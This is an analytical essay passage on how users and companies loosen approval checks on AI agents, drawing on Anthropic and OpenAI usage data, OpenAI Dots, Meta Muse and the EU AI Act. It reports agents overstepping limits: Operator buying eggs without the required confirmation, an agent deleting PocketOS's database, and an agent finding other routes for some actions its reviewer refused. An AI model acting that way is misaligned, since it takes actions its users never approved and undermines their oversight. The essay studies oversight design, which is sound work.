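|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. In the first row, newer users had fewer than 50 sessions and experienced users had about 750. In the second row, newer users had about 10 sessions.

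The two groups may differ in more than experience. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it in February 2026. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day, and people who use it that heavily may have preferred automatic approval from the start.

Agents were also working alone for longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, though the median stayed at around 45 seconds. Anthropic's own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People were therefore loosening control partly because the agent had become better at the work.

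Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls by agents that its customers had built. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. But human involvement appeared to fall from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. A model made these judgements and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so both involvement figures are probably too high.

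The settings Anthropic described in August 2026 show more drastic loosening. As of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run shell commands without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Permission checks were bypassed from the start in 25% of interactive sessions.

Hardly any of the rules were narrow. About 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that started a language interpreter such as Python. An interpreter can run a script that deletes files, so the second kind of rule permits nearly as much as the first. Many of these users probably just wanted to run their tests without interruption and may not have realised how much else they were permitting, as happened with the token that let an agent delete PocketOS's database.

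These figures don't show how much protection remained. Bypassing the checks may be far less risky in an isolated copy of a project than on a machine that holds live credentials. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that manual approval was failing, because it published the figures to support its switch to automated review.

Trębacz and colleagues describe the same problem at OpenAI, where frequent requests drove Codex users to a mode with no enforced restrictions. A strict limit can therefore protect less than a looser one. Suppose a strict limit prevents 90% of the damage from misread goals when it is on, but 40% of users get annoyed and switch it off. If all users face the same risk, it prevents 54% of the damage overall. Suppose a looser limit prevents 70% of the damage when it is on, and 5% of users switch it off. It prevents about 67% overall.

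OpenAI responded by keeping the sandbox and replacing most of the human approvals with automated ones. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 would each have interrupted the user. The automated reviewer approved 713 of those 720 and refused 7. The agent found another route for 4 of the refused actions and stopped to ask the user about the other 3. This gave the user far less reason to turn the sandbox off. How much protection remains depends on the reviewer, which is often poor at recognising unstated limits.

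### Personal agents with lasting access

Companies loosen limits too, when they design products that start work by themselves and stay connected to a user's accounts. OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026 and describes them as "always-on agents" that can connect to more than 4,000 apps (quoted in Reynar, *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users give a dot goals and define what it may do on its own.

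| What a dot may do unasked | What still needs the user |
|---|---|
| Read connected apps in search of ways to help | Approving a purchase |
| Notice that a television has become cheaper and check the shop's price-match policy | Approving the refund request |
| Spot a forgotten invoice and prepare it | Approving the invoice before the dot sends it |
| | Changing a password, which the user must do personally |

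The examples are OpenAI's own, and the television example comes from *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that the tools for unprompted background research are read-only, and that users can write rules to block actions or require approval. A dot that wrongly infers that its user wants to sell a car could therefore look up prices without doing much harm.

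OpenAI has kept its approval requirement for purchases since Operator, its earlier web agent. Futurism quoted the company as saying that Operator should ask before "any significant action, such as submitting an order or sending an email". But in February 2025, Operator bought eggs for a journalist without asking. NZ Herald carried his account and OpenAI's reply that it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". That wording suggests the confirmation depended partly on the model's behaviour. If so, it was a weaker safeguard than a payment system that blocks a purchase until the user clicks to approve it.

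Since Operator, much of the loosening has been in how long access lasts and what can start a task. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), a user approves a saved login once, and the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. The dot could therefore still be signed in from one task when it misreads the next. An OpenAI help page describes ChatGPT tasks that start when a new email or Slack message arrives and pause if an action needs approval. The user may have written the instruction weeks earlier, with different emails in mind.

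Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, a few weeks before OpenAI's Dots. Both are meant to act across a person's apps and services. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that Muse is free and that Meta plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions. This plan gives Meta a direct financial reason to ask for confirmation less often, because each request gives a customer a chance to abandon a purchase. But mistaken purchases would lead to refunds and lost trust, and the plan alone doesn't show that Meta has weakened any check.

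### What keeps limits in place

Incidents can lead companies to tighten a limit quickly, especially when the new limit hardly slows anyone down. Replit separated its test and live databases after one widely reported loss, and Railway extended its 48-hour deletion delay after another. Both changes caused users little inconvenience, and their agents still worked. But companies usually fix the gap that caused the incident, and the next incident may come from a different one.

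Employers also restrict what their staff may switch off. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three companies that use Anthropic's automated reviewer. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers hated approving each action, but the company considered skipping permissions altogether too dangerous on security and legal grounds. Its engineers also block the most dangerous commands outright. At Garner Health, a manager set the reviewer not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at Gusto still checks each action by hand when working on live infrastructure, because "you're still responsible for what happens". These are success stories chosen by a vendor, so they show that some buyers keep selective limits but not how many do.

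The engineer's remark reflects a more general legal pressure, since a company usually can't escape a claim by blaming its software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer who had relied on wrong information from its chatbot. Liability gives a firm a reason to keep limits on actions that could hurt customers, but much less reason to protect its own staff's files.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies only to high-risk systems. It requires providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so the article doesn't generally require approval of every action.

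High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and certain products covered by other EU safety laws. An agent that screens job applicants would normally count as high-risk, but one that clears an office's shared drive would not. The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It therefore has little immediate effect on most of today's office and personal agents.

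Other regulation can still delay a product. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) attributes the two-month wait for Dots in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland to the time needed for regulatory approvals. In the same period, OpenAI moved towards turning Dots on by default for enterprise customers, who had to switch them on themselves at launch.

### Abandoning checks or supervising differently

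Anthropic's usage data could mean that users are giving up protection because it is tedious, or that they are replacing approval of each step with supervision of the whole task. Anthropic favours the second interpretation because experienced users interrupt the agent more often, even though they also let more actions run without approval. It argues that oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and warns against laws that would require approval of every action. Such laws would also make the agent, which Anthropic sells, less convenient to use.

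Some of the rise in interruptions would happen even if nobody became more watchful. A user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing, while one who has turned approvals off has to interrupt it. Suppose users interrupt at a fixed rate in each mode, regardless of experience, and sessions in both modes have the same number of turns. If users interrupted 1% of turns in manual mode and 21% in automatic mode, an increase in automatic-approval sessions from 20% to 40% would account for the whole rise in interruptions from 5% to 9%. A rate as high as 21% would be good evidence of supervision. If the real rate is much lower, harder tasks or more attentive users must explain part of the rise.

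People also interrupt agents for reasons unrelated to safety. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17% were because the agent was slow, hanging or excessive, and 5% were because people had changed their requirements. Only some of the corrections would have concerned a misread goal.

Supervising an agent by interrupting it also requires somebody to be watching. That is realistic for a 45-second turn, but one Nuro engineer runs three or four sessions at once and has left an agent working from 10 pm to 5 am. He can review the resulting code in the morning, which is reasonable for work that stays in a draft but would be a poor way to supervise deletions from a live database.

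The most useful data would come from following the same users over time, recording interruptions separately for each mode and noting whether each came before or after the agent exceeded its instructions. If experienced users in automatic mode were still supervising, they should catch a good share of oversteps before any lasting damage. If they had abandoned protection, they would interrupt mostly over speed or changed plans, and would find the oversteps later or not at all.

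Researchers would also need to know what else protected each session. A user who turned off approvals but added a sandbox, backups and narrow credentials has changed the type of protection, while one who added nothing has reduced it. Anthropic has analysed about 400,000 interactive sessions from roughly 235,000 people, so it could probably study at least the timing of interruptions. For a stronger test, it could randomly assign consenting users to different default settings and compare how much unrequested damage occurs in their own projects.
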